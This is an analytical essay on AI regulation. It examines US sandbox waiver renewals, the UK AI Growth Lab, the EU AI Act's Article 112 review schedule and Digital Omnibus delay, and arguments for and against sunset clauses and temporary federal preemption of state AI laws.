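The director could refuse renewal only if relevant information or circumstances had materially changed, or if the company had broken the waiver's terms and could not fix the problem. A waiver that had produced no benefit would therefore qualify for renewal if neither ground applied. The director could perhaps treat disappointing results as changed information, but the bill does not make results a test for renewal.

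The agencies whose rules the waiver sets aside would have no formal role at renewal. The company's last report for each term would arrive 30 days before the term ends, leaving little time to check it. The reassessment would be nominal, and the burden of proof would fall on whoever wants to refuse renewal.

A waiver could also lead to the permanent repeal of a rule. Each year the director would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal, and Congress would consider it under a fast-track procedure. The director would have to explain why the waived rules should change but would not have to report reasons for keeping them. The program would end after 12 years, but the bill has no provision for waivers that outlast it. A company that received a waiver in the fifth year and renewed it four times would still hold it in the fifteenth.

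Cruz says a sandbox is "not a free pass", because companies would still have to follow other laws. Consumers could still sue for damages. An advocacy group quoted in Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight* objects to approval by silence and to the director's power to override an agency that says no. The override seems more serious, because an agency can avoid approval by silence if it answers, but it can't stop the director from overruling its answer.

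The UK government has proposed an AI Growth Lab that would also relax particular rules for a limited time. According to the government's call for evidence, which closed in January 2026, successful trials would give regulators the confidence to make the changes permanent. In June 2026, a minister was still describing what the lab "would" do (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). There is still time to decide what a trial must show before a temporary change becomes permanent. French lawmakers did not decide this for their cameras.

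### The EU's schedule of reviews

The EU AI Act has no overall end date, only a series of review clauses, set out on the European Commission's *Article 112* page. This was the schedule in April 2026:

| Deadline | What the Commission must review | Repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Every year after August 2024 | The lists of high-risk uses and banned practices | Yearly, until its delegated powers end |
| August 2, 2028 | New categories of high-risk use, transparency duties and supervision | Every four years |
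| August 2, 2028 | Progress on standards for energy-efficient models | Every four years |
| August 2, 2028 | Voluntary codes for systems that are not high-risk | Every three years |
| August 2, 2028 | Whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources | No |
| August 2, 2029 | The Act as a whole | Every four years |
| August 2, 2031 | Enforcement of the Act | No |

The first two annual reviews fell due around August 2025 and August 2026. The Commission must send their findings to the Parliament and the Council, but Article 112 only requires it to publish the report on the whole Act, not these findings. Outsiders therefore can't easily check whether the Commission did the annual reviews on time, but they could if it published even a two-page summary of each.

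Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, criticizes the whole arrangement. He compared eight EU digital laws and found that under all of them, only the Commission could start a revision. In six, phrases such as "where appropriate" made the response to a review optional. He writes that under Article 112 the Commission "may" propose changes to the AI Act. The article's wording is slightly stronger, saying that the Commission "shall, if necessary" do so, but the Commission decides what is necessary, so his criticism mostly stands.

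The largest change to the Act so far came from outside this schedule. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The proposal led to a 16-month delay in the high-risk rules for the listed uses and a one-year delay for products.

The delay leaves reviewers with much less to examine. The product rules now start on August 2, 2028, the same day that several reviews are due. The report on the whole Act is due a year later, when the rules for listed uses will have applied for only 20 months. In its guidance, the Commission asks for three years of data, which will not be available for the product rules until August 2031. Moving the review dates by the same amount as the start dates would have avoided this.

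The Omnibus also shows that the side that benefits from inaction does not always win. If lawmakers had done nothing, the high-risk rules would have started in August 2026. Those who wanted a delay had to get a law passed before then, and they did.

### The argument for sunsets on AI laws

The case for putting end dates on AI laws has three premises:

1. AI changes in ways that lawmakers cannot predict, so rules written today will fit badly later.
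2. Rules that no longer fit tend to stay in force, because repealing a law is hard.
3. An end date makes lawmakers examine a rule before they keep it.

Schrepel defends the claim about unpredictability most forcefully. He points out that the EU had to add a chapter on general-purpose models when it was already drafting the AI Act. He argues that some rules "must die" for the regulatory system to survive, and he wants "controlled obsolescence and renewal". But he would keep basic principles, such as fundamental rights and liability, in stable laws and let technical details change quickly.

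The rules in an AI law can become outdated at different speeds. A rule that covers models trained with more than a certain amount of computation may be out of date in two years. A duty to tell patients that they are talking to a machine will make sense for as long as patients care about the difference. An end date on the whole law would remove the old threshold but put the patients' protection at risk.

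The evidence that outdated rules persist is mixed. Gersen is right that repeal is generally difficult, but Utah narrowed its disclosure duty within a year, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules before they began to apply. In both cases, companies had a clear interest in changing the rule. Rules that burden people with less influence may last much longer.

The claim that expiry forces a review is the weakest of the three, because an end date makes lawmakers vote but doesn't by itself give them a reason to read the evidence first. Utah's extension rewrote a disclosure duty, but it also gave the waiver program two more years when there were almost no results to examine. The longer record of state sunset laws also shows that the quality of review depends heavily on staff and time.

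### Companies that wait for a rule to end

As Gersen warned, companies may wait out a temporary duty that is expensive to meet. Suppose a testing rule would cost a company F to prepare for, and ignoring it costs P a year in fines and lost contracts. The rule lasts T years and has a chance r of being renewed once for the same length. Leaving aside running costs, the company saves money by complying from the start only if

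F < P × T × (1 + r).

If complying costs a company $3 million (F), the fine for not complying is $1 million a year (P), and the rule has a 40% chance of renewal, then ignoring a two-year rule costs $2.8 million on average. That is less than the cost of complying, so the company waits. Ignoring a four-year rule costs $5.6 million on average, so the company complies. Doubling the fines under the two-year rule would have the same effect.

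This objection is strong for rules that require new equipment or staff, but weak for simple bans. California's police did not have to build anything to obey the body-camera ban, and San Diego was preparing to comply before the ban began. A short term is therefore less harmful for a ban than for a testing requirement.

### Who turns up to defend the rule

Critics also worry that industry will be better organized when a rule comes up for renewal. Wegrich and colleagues found nearly the opposite in Germany, where the officials behind a rule were usually ready to defend it. The two American cases suggest that the outcome depends on whether a rule has its own agency. Utah's Act had created an office with staff and a program to run, and its extension passed in 11 days. California's ban had no such agency, so campaign groups and a few legislators had to defend it.

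Two cases can't establish a pattern, and police officers in California are a more powerful lobby than most opponents of an AI disclosure rule. Still, anyone drafting a temporary restriction should ask who will be paid to defend it when it expires. If nobody will be, the law could require a public body to report on the restriction's effects before the vote on renewal.

Legislatures also run late, as the EU's did with the scanning exemption. Briefly extending a permission prolongs an activity that nobody has reassessed. A brief extension is safer for a restriction because it keeps a protection in place while legislators finish their review, though it also delays a use that may turn out to be harmless. A drafter who fears accidental gaps could therefore allow one automatic extension, limited to a few months, for restrictions only.

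### Temporary limits on state laws

Congress has also considered end dates for federal limits on state AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many of these laws, but the Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1. A bipartisan draft that Roll Call described in 2026 would override state laws for three years.

If such an override expired, states could regulate again without action from Congress, and companies that preferred a single national rule would have to ask for an extension. That gives both sides a reason to negotiate a federal law in the meantime. But a state could still need a year or two to use its full authority after regaining it, because legislators have little reason to write rules they cannot enforce during the override, and an attorney general is unlikely to keep a team of specialists with no cases to bring. A three-year override may therefore give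 companies closer to five years without state rules.
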